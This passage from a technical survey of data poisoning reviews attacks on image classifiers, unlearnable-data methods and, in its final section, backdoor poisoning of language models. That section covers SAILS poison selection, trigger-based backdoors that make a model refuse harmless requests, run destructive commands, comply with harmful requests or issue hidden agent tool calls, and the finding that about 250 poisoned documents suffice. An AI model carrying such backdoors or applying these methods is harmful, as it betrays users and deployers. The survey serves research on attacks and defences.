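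An experiment could separate these explanations by comparing SAPA with ordinary gradient matching at equal margins, with both attacks pushing the target equally deep into the wrong class on the surrogate. If SAPA's advantage disappeared, flatness itself would not explain it. Replacing v with a random shift of the same length would show whether the worst direction matters.

### Sharpness depends on how the parameters are scaled

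Flatness is also hard to use as an explanation because it depends on the arbitrary scaling of the network's weights. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, studied networks with rectifier units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights going into such a unit by a positive number and dividing the weights coming out by the same number leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but can make the minimum arbitrarily sharp.

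Consider a network with one such unit, whose output is w2 · max(0, w1 x), and suppose the attacker wants an output of 1 at x = 1. The attacker's loss is

Q = ½(w1 w2 − 1)²

whenever w1 is positive. The parameters (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give exactly the same output for every x, and Q is zero for both. With ρ = 0.05, the worst nearby loss is about 0.0026 around (1, 1) and 0.125 around (10, 0.1), nearly 50 times as large. An attacker who used sharpness to compare them would strongly prefer the first, although they are the same classifier.

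Tan and colleagues describe a common remedy, which is to measure each parameter's shift relative to the parameter's size. The ball ‖v‖ ≤ ρ becomes ‖T⁻¹v‖ ≤ ρ, where T is a diagonal matrix of the parameters' absolute values. In the example, a 3% change in w1 now counts the same whether w1 is 1 or 10, and both networks have a worst nearby loss of about 0.0026. But *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) calls the general problem unsolved, because methods that handle one kind of rescaling can fail under another, such as rescaling single neurons.

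Rescaling does limited practical damage to SAPA, because the attacker computes v on one normally trained surrogate and never has to compare it with a rescaled copy. But scaling still affects which nearby model counts as the worst. Around (w1, w2) = (10, 0.1), a small change in w2 affects the output 100 times as much as an equal change in w1, so the shift v falls almost entirely on w2, whereas around (1, 1) it falls equally on both. The same ρ can also be a large shift in one architecture and a negligible one in another, so an attacker cannot assume that ρ = 0.05 suits every surrogate.

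### A theory of flatness and transfer for adversarial examples

Adversarial examples also have to transfer, since an attacker often makes them on surrogate models and uses them against a model that is out of reach. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, prove a bound that connects their transfer to flatness. For an adversarial example x made on K surrogates, it has the form

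loss on victims ≤ loss on surrogates + sharpness + D/c₁ + c₂r + confidence term

The losses are averages, and a low loss means the attack works. D measures how differently the surrogates and the victims respond to examples that fool the surrogates. The number r is an upper limit on the surrogate loss, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that must jointly satisfy a condition. The confidence term accounts for the attacker having only K surrogates, and holds with a probability that the attacker can choose.

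Several parts of this do not carry over to poisons, so it supports SAPA's argument less than it appears to. Sharpness here means the rise in loss when the *input* x moves slightly while all the models stay fixed, whereas SAPA shifts the model's parameters. The closest equivalent for poisoning would be to shift the poisons' pixels and retrain, which is a different calculation and requires much more computation.

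The bound also assumes that the victims come from a fixed distribution of models. An adversarial example does not change the models it is used on, so the attacker can treat the surrogates as a sample and ask how well an average over them predicts the average over other models. But poisons change the victims, so each new set of poisons produces a new distribution of trained models, and a surrogate trained on clean data is not a sample from any of these distributions.

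SAPA also has a problem because it uses only one surrogate. The confidence term is the square root of a fraction with 2(K − 1) in the denominator, so there is no bound when K = 1. A moderate number of surrogates would not help much, because the numerator grows with the number of values the attacker can change, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. If the radius of the sharpness term equals the perturbation budget, 24 surrogates give a confidence term of about 5, although the loss only runs from 0 to 1. The attacker would need more than 500 surrogates to bring the term below 1. A poisoner who alters 500 such images changes about 1.5 million values, and a bound of the same form would then need several hundred times as many surrogates.

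The distinction between sharpness and D is still useful for thinking about transfer. An attack can be perfectly flat on the surrogates and still fail because the victims respond differently. Zheng and colleagues represent this difference with a separate term, D, which flatness does not reduce. They note that an attacker cannot calculate D without access to the victims, and use it only as a guide to choosing surrogates. Gradient matching shows the same pattern, since VGG11 surrogates improved its transfer to VGG11 victims but extra ResNet-18s did not.

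Zheng and colleagues' own attack, DRAP, combines flatness and diversity by looking for flatness around the adversarial example on each of several surrogates, chosen for their different weaknesses. It outperformed 23 other attacks, and both flatness and diversity contributed. A poisoning attack could similarly compute a worst nearby model around each of several surrogates with different architectures, but the attacker would have to train all of them and would lose most of the computational saving that makes SAPA attractive.

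## Lowering overall accuracy: small poison fractions and unlearnable data

Researchers use the name "availability attack" for two things. In one, an attacker corrupts a few percent of the training data to lower the model's overall accuracy. In the other, the owner of a dataset perturbs nearly every image before publishing it, so that anyone who trains on the images without permission gets a useless model. Researchers call such images unlearnable examples.

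An attacker with only a few poisons has to overcome the effect of many clean examples. A data owner who perturbs all of their data doesn't face this problem, but can't control how much clean data the victim adds, which initial weights the victim uses, or what task the model is trained for.

### Gradient Cancelling

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, avoid simulating the victim's training by choosing its result first. They pick a set of bad parameters w and then look for poisons that would make training stop there. Write g_c for the average gradient of the clean examples at w, g_p for the average gradient of the poisons, and ε for the number of poisons per clean example. Training can stop at w only if

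g_c + ε g_p = 0

The clean examples push the parameters away from w, and the poisons have to push back equally hard. The Gradient Cancelling attack therefore minimises

½‖g_c + ε g_p‖²

by adjusting the poisons' pixels while w stays fixed. This takes no unrolling, inverse Hessian or retraining. Gradient matching also works at fixed parameters, but it copies only the direction of a gradient, whereas here the lengths have to match as well.

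A method that directly overwrites a trained model's parameters, within a limit on how far they may move, produces the bad parameters. The poisons start as randomly chosen clean training images and keep their labels. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, after victims retrain from scratch. TGDA is the earlier attack that uses implicit hypergradients.

| Victim | Overwriting the model | Gradient Cancelling, ε = 0.03 | Gradient Cancelling, ε = 1 | TGDA, ε = 0.03 | Gradient matching, ε = 0.03 |
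|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.87 | 22.97 | 67.01 | 2.79 | 3.33 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.69 | 13.73 | 18.33 | 5.54 | 6.01 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 24.77 | 13.22 | 20.15 | 4.42 | 5.53 |

Gradient Cancelling did much better than both older attacks, but its poisons on MNIST could take values outside the range of real images. When Lu and colleagues clipped them to that range, the attack lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by only 11.3 points at ε = 0.03. This may partly explain why it lowered accuracy by less than one point in the comparison with the metagradient attack, where every poison had to be a valid image.

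For logistic regression, whose loss is convex, a zero gradient at w means that w is a minimum. But a neural network has many points where training could stop, and the method does not steer a new run towards w. All the victim models used the same random seed, so the results do not measure how much a new seed would weaken the attack.

### How many poisons a bad model needs

Some parameters are out of reach unless the attacker adds enough poisons. For logistic regression with labels of +1 and −1, let x̃ be an example's input multiplied by its label, and let t = w · x̃. The model classifies the example correctly when t is positive. The inner product of w with the example's gradient is

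−t / (1 + e^t)

This can be as large as the attacker likes, but never falls below about −0.28, which it reaches at t ≈ 1.28. At a bad w the clean examples usually give a positive average, and each poison can offset at most 0.28 of it. The attacker therefore needs

ε ≥ (w · g_c) / 0.28

With c classes, the constant becomes W((c − 1)/e), where W is Lambert's function, the inverse of x·eˣ. For ten classes it is about 1.1.

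Suppose x̃ = 1 for every clean example. A model with w = −0.1 misclassifies all of them, and each contributes 0.1/(1 + e^(−0.1)) = 0.0525, so the attacker needs at least 0.19 poisoned examples per clean example. A model with w = −2 misclassifies the same examples with more confidence, and the minimum rises to 6.3.

However, the attacker can get by with 0.19 only by placing poisons at x̃ ≈ −12.8, far from any clean example. If x̃ must stay between −1 and 1, the best poison is a clean example with its label flipped. It offsets only 0.0475, so the attacker needs more wrong labels than right ones, 1.1 for each clean example.

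In least-squares regression, any fraction of poisons, however small, can produce any parameters if the inputs and outputs are unlimited, because the gradient of a single poison can then be as large as necessary in any direction.

For linear classifiers with two classes and unlimited inputs, the bound is sufficient as well as necessary, apart from some special cases. On a toy dataset, Gradient Cancelling reduced the accuracy of logistic regression from 100% to 0% once ε reached the bound. For neural networks the bound is only necessary. The ten-class formula gives a bound of at least 0.33 poisons per clean example for the bad ResNet-18 parameters in the table, but Lu and colleagues found the two-class formula, which gives 1.29, a better guide in practice.

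By either figure, a 3% poison fraction is far too small, yet it caused nearly two-thirds as much damage as overwriting the model. The bound limits which parameters the attacker can reach exactly, but it doesn't limit the loss of accuracy in the same way, because an incomplete cancellation can still leave the victim with an inaccurate model.

### Gradient inversion: new poisons at every step

*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) studies a far more powerful attacker, who sees the model's current parameters at every training step and adds new poisons to each batch. The attacker also knows the optimiser and has data from the same distribution as the training set, but cannot see the clean data in each batch.

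The attack starts from a malicious gradient like those a dishonest participant could send when many computers train one model together. It then searches for images that produce a similar gradient, using a technique from privacy research that reconstructs training images from their gradients. An exact match may not exist, because an image usually has far fewer adjustable values than a network has parameters.

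The most effective target was ḡ − zσ, where ḡ is the attacker's estimate of the average clean gradient and σ is the standard deviation of each of its entries across examples. The attacker chooses z to change the combined update as much as possible, then adjusts the images to minimise

‖g_p − (ḡ − zσ)‖²

When poisons made up 1% of each batch, three of four training runs of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 diverged, leaving accuracy near the 10% expected from guessing. The poisons were all valid images but did not look natural. The attack was weaker when the poisons had to stay close to real images.

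The attack's effect also depended on the optimiser. With Adam, which rescales each update, poisoning 1% of the data lowered the best validation accuracy only from 67.1% to 66.3%, and poisoning 20% lowered it to 62.1%. The attack was much less successful on vision transformers, even with more poisons.

This attack can lower accuracy so much with only 1% of the data poisoned because it only has to keep training from settling at good parameters, not make it settle at bad ones. The attacker also watches the run and corrects the poisons during training, so they never have to survive retraining. Bouaziz and colleagues describe their setting as a worst case and leave attacks through a surrogate model to future work.

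### Unlearnable data: two substitutes for the bilevel problem

The owner of a dataset would like to choose a small perturbation δ_i for each image x_i so that a model trained on the perturbed images has a high loss on clean test images. This is a bilevel problem, with the usual difficulty of differentiating through training. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, explain that most methods solve one of two easier problems instead. With L(θ, δ) for the average training loss on the perturbed images, these are

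- error-minimising noise: min over δ of min over θ of L(θ, δ)
- error-maximising noise: max over δ of min over θ of L(θ, δ)

Both replace the test loss with the training loss. This removes the hard part of the hypergradient, because the total derivative of L at the trained parameters θ* is

dL/dδ = ∂L/∂δ + (∇θL)ᵀ dθ*/dδ

and ∇θL is zero at a minimum. The owner can therefore ignore how the trained parameters respond to the noise and differentiate only with respect to the pixels. The disadvantage is that neither problem mentions test accuracy, so a solution need not lower it.

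Hanxun Huang and colleagues introduced error-minimising noise in *Unlearnable Examples* (2021). They alternate between training a surrogate model for a few steps and adjusting the noise for a few steps, both to lower the same loss. The aim is to make each image so easy to fit that the model learns little from its real content. With two classes, the slope of the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m) as the margin m grows. If the noise alone produces a margin of 6, the image has about 1/200 of the effect on training that it would have at the decision boundary.

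Fowl and colleagues proposed the error-maximising version in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021). They perturb each image to fool a surrogate model but keep its correct label. For example, a picture of a frog might contain faint patterns that the surrogate classifies as a truck. A victim model trained on such images learns to associate those patterns with frogs, and can then misclassify real trucks.

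### The shortcut explanation

Although the two methods push the training loss in opposite directions, both produce noise that reveals the label. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) summarises the leading explanation, which Da Yu and colleagues published in 2022. They found that the noise in several unlearnable datasets was almost perfectly linearly separable, so a linear classifier can predict the labels from the noise alone. A network trained on the images can use this shortcut instead of learning what the objects look like, but clean test images do not contain it.

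Artificial noise gives more direct evidence. Yu's group also generated linearly separable patterns without optimising them against any model. When He and colleagues added such patterns to every CIFAR-10 training image, test accuracy fell from 94.8% to 13.5%. Noise that makes the label easy to read is therefore enough to lower accuracy, though other kinds of noise may also work in other ways.

### SAPA's noise and the effect of clean data

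He et al. added one step to the methods for generating both kinds of noise. Before each update of the noise, SAPA moves the surrogate's parameters a short distance in the direction that weakens the noise most. For error-minimising noise, the attacker's loss is the training loss, so SAPA optimises for flat training loss here, which it does not do in its targeted and backdoor attacks.

The next table shows the test accuracy of ResNet-18 victims on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Lower accuracy means better protection for the data owner.

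| Noise | All images perturbed | 80% perturbed | 50% perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Error-minimising | 21.2% | 87.1% | 93.4% |
| Error-minimising with SAPA | 10.9% | 83.7% | 90.0% |
| Error-maximising | 11.9% | 88.2% | 92.2% |
| Error-maximising with SAPA | 9.6% | 84.6% | 90.1% |

SAPA lowers accuracy to the level of guessing when every image carries the noise, but 10,000 clean images are enough to bring it back above 80%. The shortcut doesn't work on the clean images, so they keep producing large gradients until the network learns their real content.

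Even the small accuracy drops seen when half the data is perturbed overstate the protection, because a victim who discarded that half would also lose some accuracy. Zhang and colleagues compared the two cases for error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10. Training on the clean half alone gave 91.16% accuracy, and adding the perturbed half raised this to 92.51%, so the supposedly unlearnable images helped the victim.

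Their own method makes the images ambiguous instead of easy. It tries to raise the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier, by moving images of different classes closer together in a network's feature space. Perturbing half of CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy to 69.68%, so the perturbed images interfered with learning from the clean ones. Perturbing all the images lowered it to 28.12%, a weaker result than SAPA's. The method's proof guarantees only that an estimate of the Bayes error on the perturbed data will not fall, which does not directly guarantee lower accuracy on clean test images.

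Changes to the victim's training also affect how well the poison works, even when every image is perturbed. SAPA still lowered accuracy more than plain error-minimising noise when the victim switched to Adam (10.4% against 19.7%) or SAM (11.3% against 28.9%). Both were much weaker against Mix-Up, where accuracy was 36.7% with SAPA and 40.8% with plain noise, and against a pre-trained vision transformer (36.5% and 40.6%). Adversarial training restored accuracy to 73.2% even with SAPA.

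### Pre-trained victims and BAIT

The vision transformer result involves both a new architecture and pre-training. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested pre-training separately. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 images with error-minimising noise reached 16.42% accuracy. One pre-trained on ImageNet reached 61.82% after fine-tuning on the noisy images, compared with 84.10% after fine-tuning on clean ones.

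They then replaced the pre-trained layers with randomly initialized ones, a few at a time, and accuracy fell steadily. Noisy images also changed the pre-trained network's parameters about as much as clean images did. A network that already has useful features can apparently learn to connect them to the labels before it comes to rely on the shortcut.

Their method, BAIT, trains the noise to overrule those features. It uses one noise pattern per class. Let δ^i be the pattern for class i, and let x^i be an image from that class with label y^i. BAIT solves

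min over δ of the average loss of f_θ(x^i + δ^j) on label y^j, for j ≠ i

subject to θ = argmin over θ of the average loss of f_θ(x^i + δ^i) on label y^i

In BAIT's inner problem, a pre-trained surrogate learns from images that carry their own class's noise. In the outer problem, the noise for trucks, for example, must make the surrogate classify a frog as a truck. Because the two problems have different losses, the derivative of the outer loss must now account for how the trained parameters change with the noise. BAIT approximates this change by unrolling one training step.

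The wrong label j starts as the class that the surrogate most easily confuses with the true one, then becomes a random class, and finally the least similar class. Using only the most easily confused class reduced the victim's accuracy to 23.68%. Adding the random stage lowered it to 20.60%, and using all three stages lowered it to 14.40%.

This improvement seems to come from requiring the noise to override the image, not from the pre-trained surrogate alone. When Li and colleagues used the same surrogate to generate error-minimising noise, models trained on the poisoned data still reached 59.84% accuracy.

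BAIT also worked when the surrogate and victim were pre-trained on different data. Noise made with an ImageNet-trained surrogate held CIFAR-10 accuracy to 20.58% for a victim pre-trained on CIFAR-100, compared with 48.58% for error-minimising noise. In a harder test, noise made on CIFAR-10 was applied to 100 ImageNet classes, and the victim was pre-trained on 100 other ImageNet classes. Accuracy was 24.22% with BAIT, compared with 51.98% for error-minimising noise. BAIT still outperformed other methods on vision transformers, although unlearnable data was generally less effective against these models.

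All these tests perturb the whole training set, so they don't show whether BAIT would still work if some of the data were clean. Strong JPEG compression can remove the noise. At the lowest quality setting tested, accuracy recovered to 68.08%, though compression that strong also reduced the accuracy of a model trained on clean images to 73.95%.

### New tasks and a flatter noise generator

A shortcut to class labels is of little use to a model that learns a different task from the same images. Ye and colleagues tested unlearnable images on Taskonomy, a dataset with labels for many vision tasks, and found that they did little harm to models trained on tasks such as segmentation, which divides an image into regions.

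Qu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples*, try to make noise that works on tasks the data owner never simulated. They train a network to generate error-minimising noise against surrogates for several tasks. Each update has four parts:

1. Take a trial step that improves the generator's noise for one task.
2. Measure how well the updated generator works on a different task, and compute the gradient of this loss through the trial step.
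3. Move the original generator a short distance uphill on the loss for the first task, and measure how much that loss rises.
4. Return to the original generator and update it, using the gradients from all three parts.

Step 2 favours noise that carries over between tasks, and step 3 favours a loss that is flat in the generator's parameters, whereas SAPA seeks flatness in the surrogate's parameters. A flat generator should make similar noise after small changes to its parameters, but this does not imply that the noise will work on every nearby victim.

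The main test used a generator trained on six forms of interactive segmentation, in which a person marks the object to outline. Victim models then trained on Taskonomy images perturbed by this generator. UnSeg is an earlier generator trained without steps 2 and 3.

| Victim's task and measure | Clean images | UnSeg | Full method | Without the flatness step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, overlap with the true regions | 41.1 | 36.6 | 21.5 | 29.5 |
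| Scene recognition, accuracy | 71.0% | 68.9% | 45.2% | 54.0% |
| Keypoint detection, error | 3.1 | 4.9 | 16.5 | 12.5 |

The flatness step produces a sizeable part of the gain on all three tasks. Removing the cross-task step instead weakened the method more, giving a segmentation score of 32.5. Scene recognition is probably a better test of transfer than segmentation, because segmentation resembles the generator's training tasks. The victim models still learned a good deal about scene recognition, but a second generator, trained on a broader mix of tasks, lowered their accuracy to 33.0%.

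### Measuring learnability by sharpness

Ye and colleagues argue that test accuracy is a poor measure of unlearnability because it depends on the task and doesn't show what happens during training. They propose Sharpness-Aware Learnability (SAL), which applies the sharpness measure to one layer at a time and counts both decreases and increases in the training loss. When SAL is low, small changes to the layer hardly affect the loss, so the layer has little to learn from the data. They compute SAL with a radius of 0.05 throughout training and use a model trained on clean data to set a threshold between "learnable" and "unlearnable" parameters. The Unlearnable Distance is the average number of learnable parameters in the poisoned model divided by the number in the clean one. A value near zero means the noise has kept the model from learning almost anything.

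On CIFAR-10 the distance was 0.187 for error-minimising noise and 1.639 for error-maximising noise. The victims' accuracies were similar, at 26.52% and 29.85%. The gap in distance fits how the two kinds of noise work. Error-minimising noise lets the model fit its data quickly, after which the gradients are small and the loss is flat. Error-maximising noise keeps the model learning the wrong things. Ye and colleagues conclude that error-maximising noise does not make data truly unlearnable.

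A data owner who wants to prevent useful training would not care about this distinction. On 100 ImageNet classes, five of the six methods had a distance above 1, which suggests more learning than on clean data, yet models trained on their poisoned data had an accuracy of 5% or less. A high distance therefore doesn't mean that a dataset is useful, although a low one may identify one way of spoiling it.

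The published comparison between architectures also seems to contain an error. The distance should compare two models with the same architecture, but most of the figures for error-maximising noise appear to have been divided by the clean ResNet-18's count. The paper gives 0.584 for the vision transformer and concludes that the distance falls as models become more complex. Dividing by the transformer's own clean count gives 1.69, slightly more than ResNet-18's 1.64, which does not support that conclusion.

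## Language models: searching over sets of poisoned examples

Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Searching for poisoned examples is difficult because words cannot change gradually and a single training run can take too much computation to repeat many times. But most victims fine-tune a published model instead of training their own, so the attacker often knows the starting parameters, which removes much of the uncertainty about retraining.

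Researchers first adapted the gradient methods used on images. A more recent approach uses no gradients and treats fine-tuning as an experiment that the attacker can run only a limited number of times.

### Gradients for discrete text

*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack meant to make a sentiment classifier label any review containing a chosen phrase, such as a film title, as positive. The poisoned examples must not contain the phrase, so that a victim cannot find them by searching for it. Like MetaPoison, the attack unrolls training, but for only one step. It averages the gradient over surrogate models trained with different seeds and stopped at different epochs.

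Each poison starts as a sentence that contains the phrase, and the algorithm then replaces one token at a time. A network represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. Swapping a token with embedding e for one with embedding e′ changes the attacker's loss by roughly

(e′ − e) · ∇ₑQ

The algorithm ranks the whole vocabulary by this estimate, computes the actual loss for the best 50 candidates, and keeps the best one.

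With 50 of these poisons among about 67,000 training examples, newly fine-tuned victim models labelled 49% of negative reviews containing the film title as positive. Unoptimised poisons, which contained the phrase, were easier to find but succeeded 100% of the time for all three phrases tested.

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) applies gradient matching to pre-training. A dataset's owner wants to detect whether someone has trained a model on it, so the owner adds poisons that teach the model a secret response to a secret prompt, without including that pair in the data. The owner adjusts the poisons so that their training gradient matches the gradient of the secret pair. Because text isn't differentiable, the owner keeps a probability for every token at each position and feeds the surrogate the average of the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. After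 adjusting the probabilities, the owner uses them to sample real tokens.

The victim models started training from new random parameters. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, poisons making up less than 0.005% of the training tokens left a trace that had a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁵ of arising by chance. Leaving this trace is easier than controlling what the model writes, because the test only requires the secret tokens to be among the model's most likely predictions.

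The poisons also transferred between model sizes. Bouaziz and colleagues used surrogates with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters to attack a victim with 135 million, testing four secrets with one-token responses. The probabilities of the results arising by chance were about 8 × 10⁻⁴, 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻¹¹, respectively. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, these correspond to one, two and three of the four responses appearing in the victim's top ten predictions. The largest surrogate did best, but it produced only two more hits than the surrogate of the victim's own size. All the models shared a design and a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and Bouaziz and colleagues do not guarantee that the poisons would work with another tokenizer.

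Here, too, putting the secret pair directly in the training data worked better than using optimised poisons. The optimised poisons were also poorly hidden, since a standard text-quality classifier flagged all of them.

### Fine-tuning as a costly query

An attacker who writes ordinary poisons, which openly show the trigger and the wanted response, still has to choose which prompts to attach them to. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) compared randomly chosen prompts with prompts picked by a simple score based on words and short phrases. The random prompts did better on new sentiment datasets, but the score worked on a wider range of tasks.

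In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) show that an attack's success can depend heavily on which examples the attacker poisons. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. In their three settings, a trigger makes the model refuse harmless requests, output a destructive system command, or agree to harmful requests. With the model, the clean data and the number of poisons fixed, success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the choice of examples.

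Their attacker solves

max over D_p of R(D_p), where D_p contains k examples from a fixed pool

R(D_p) is the attack success rate after fine-tuning on the clean data and the poisons. This is still a bilevel problem, with fine-tuning as the inner problem, but the attacker learns only the final result of each run. In the small-scale refusal setting, the attacker chooses four examples from 900, which gives about 27 billion possible sets. At three minutes per run, testing them all on one processor would take about 155,000 years.

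### Why the best examples can make a poor set

The obvious shortcut is to score each example separately and take the k best. Influence functions provide such scores. But this assumes that the examples' effects add up, whereas in general

R(D_p) = c + Σ aᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼ + …

The first sum runs over the examples in the set and the second over pairs of them. If bᵢⱼ is negative, examples i and j are redundant and achieve less together than the sum of their separate effects. If it is positive, they are complementary and achieve more.

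Suppose poisons A and B each have a 30% success rate alone, but only 35% together because they teach the model nearly the same thing. Poison C has a 10% success rate alone and 60% with A. Picking the two poisons with the highest individual scores would give A and B, although A and C are a much better pair. More accurate individual scores would not help, because the scores here are already exact.

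Muhamed and colleagues found strong interactions between poisoned examples in the refusal setting. A search that added whichever example helped most at each step reached 0% success with two poisons, 33% with three and 76% with four. The four examples that worked best individually reached only 49% together, although they would have been the best set if success simply rose with the sum of the separate effects. Using the best single example four times gave 0%. The jump from 0% to 76% would not by itself show interactions between particular examples, because it could also come from a threshold that the combined effect has to pass.

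Influence scores are also unreliable for ranking single examples. Muhamed and colleagues compared the rankings from TRAK, an influence method that uses compressed gradients, with the results of fine-tuning on each example alone. The rank correlations were 0.52, 0.23 and −0.17 in the three settings, so in the last one TRAK tended to rank worse examples higher. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* cites several studies of large language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting examples.

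A larger search can make the problem worse. On a smaller model, Muhamed and colleagues enlarged the pool from 900 to 50,000 examples. The TRAK scores of the selected sets rose, but their success rate fell from 36% to 16%, because the search increasingly found sets whose scores overstated their effectiveness.

### The SAILS search

Muhamed and colleagues' method, SAILS, learns to score whole sets:

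1. Draw 500 random poison sets, fine-tune the model on each, and measure its loss on the wanted response when the trigger is present.
2. Train a small language model, the scorer, to predict this loss from the text of all the poisons in a set.
3. Draw 500,000 new sets and score them all, which takes about five minutes.
4. Fine-tune on a shortlist of ten sets, eight with the best scores and two chosen at random.
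5. Add the ten results to the scorer's training data, retrain it, and repeat from step 3 until the budget runs out. Keep the best set measured so far.

The scorer predicts loss because the success rate carries too little information. In the refusal setting, 82% of random sets had a success rate of exactly zero, but their losses still differed.

The scorer does not have to identify the best set, only to get a good one onto the shortlist. Write R̂ for the predicted success, and suppose that the shortlist contains the sets with the highest predictions. If D* is the best of the proposed sets, the success lost by testing only the shortlist is at most

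[R(D*) − R̂(D*)]₊ + min over the shortlist of [R̂(D) − R(D)]₊

where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. For example, suppose the best set would achieve 80% but the scorer predicts 70%, so it misses the shortlist. Every set on the shortlist then has a prediction of at least 70%. If the scorer overrates one of them by only five points, that set achieves at least 65%, and the attacker loses at most 15 points.

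Retraining the scorer matters because the search uses it on extreme cases. The chance that 500 random sets include any of the top ten in 500,000 is about 1%, so the first scorer was probably not trained on any set as good as those it must rank. Using the scorer to choose new sets to label raised success by 3–8 points compared with labelling the same number of random sets.

### Results at equal cost

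The table gives success rates on new prompts in the small-scale settings. Each search used 1,500 fine-tuning runs.

| Method | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average random set | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| Best random set | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| Best set ranked by TRAK and text similarity | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| SAILS | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

Muhamed and colleagues report that SAILS beats the strongest influence methods by 30 points on average, but those methods had only ten runs each. With equal compute, SAILS leads by 21 points, and the influence method does no better on average than random search. The SAILS figures also come from the best version of the search in each setting. Scoring random sets, as in step 3, gave 67%, 88% and 62%.

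SAILS needs no access to the model's parameters, so it also works through a commercial fine-tuning service. With two poisoned examples among 202, it reached 72% on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, after 200 runs, compared with 46% for the best of 200 random pairs. In a simulated shop, two poisoned shopping sessions made an agent buy an item of the attacker's choice 91% of the time, but the best of 750 random pairs did so 84% of the time.

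### Transferring the scorer and transferring the poisons

An attacker can train the scorer on small runs and use it to choose poisons for larger ones. Muhamed and colleagues used scorers trained on about 1,500 small runs to rank poison sets for fine-tuning with more clean data, more poisons and twice as many epochs. They then tested about ten sets at full scale.

| Method | Refusal | Command | Compliance |
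|---|---|---|---|
| Average random set | 20% | 29% | 34% |
| Best of 120 random sets | 58% | 49% | 48% |
| Best TRAK-based set | 48% | 43% | 56% |
| SAILS with small-scale scorer | 80% | 69% | 58% |

The fairest comparison is the row for 120 random sets, because testing them takes about as much computing time as SAILS, including its small-scale runs. SAILS does better by 17 points on average. The refusal scorer learned from sets of four poisons and ranked sets of nine, so what it learned was not specific to one set size. But the base model, the pool and the trigger stayed the same, and the attacker could still test the shortlist on the full-scale task.

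A poisoner who does not know the victim's model needs poisons that transfer between models. Muhamed and colleagues tested this by fixing ten SAILS sets and ten random sets and fine-tuning nine other models on each. The best SAILS set gave a lower loss than the best random set on six of the nine models for refusal, four for command and six for compliance. SAILS therefore won 16 of 27 comparisons, but if each comparison were a fair coin toss, 16 or more wins would occur 22% of the time.

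The margins were also often tiny. The clearest gain for refusal was on Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model used for the search. On five of the nine models, the best refusal set still had a loss above 1. Random sets on the original model had an average loss of 0.86 and succeeded only 4% of the time, so the attack probably failed on most of those five, although losses on different models are not strictly comparable. There is good evidence that the scorer transfers between scales, but little evidence that a fixed set of poisons transfers between models.

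The search also does not account for variation between random seeds. Muhamed and colleagues used full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses all the data, so training on a given set always gives the same result. When they retrained on the selected sets with ordinary small batches and five seeds, SAILS still beat the influence methods on average, but success varied substantially between seeds.

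### Poisons without optimisation

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, made each poisoned document from ordinary text followed by a trigger and then gibberish, without using a surrogate or search. They pre-trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using three seeds for each configuration. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

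In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also largely determined the attack's success, even when Souly and colleagues increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) finds that overall damage to a language model instead grows roughly as a power of the poison rate.

In the SAILS experiments, doubling the clean data reduced success to 0% in all three settings, but only with full-batch training. With small batches, success still reached up to 71% for some seeds, so the experiments don't clearly contradict the fixed-number rule.

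The poisons' weight in each training step may explain the difference. With full batches, four poisons among 204 examples have a combined weight of 4/204 in each step, or 0.98 over 50 epochs. Doubling the 200 clean examples cuts this total to 0.50. With batches of 32, each poison has a weight of 1/32 whenever it appears, and it appears once per epoch however large the dataset is. The total is therefore 50 × 4/32 = 6.25 with either 200 or 400 clean examples. This calculation leaves out the effect of the clean examples and any rescaling by the optimiser, but it suggests why the number of poisons matters more than their share of the dataset in ordinary training.

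The number needed is not the same for every attack:

- *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a threshold of about 50 poisons for a backdoor that makes models comply with harmful requests. It held for fine-tuning sets of 1,000–10,000 examples and models with one to eight billion parameters.
- *SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes an agent issue hidden tool calls. In 161 fine-tuning runs, it never took hold with fewer than 750 poisons, even when they made up 49% of the data.
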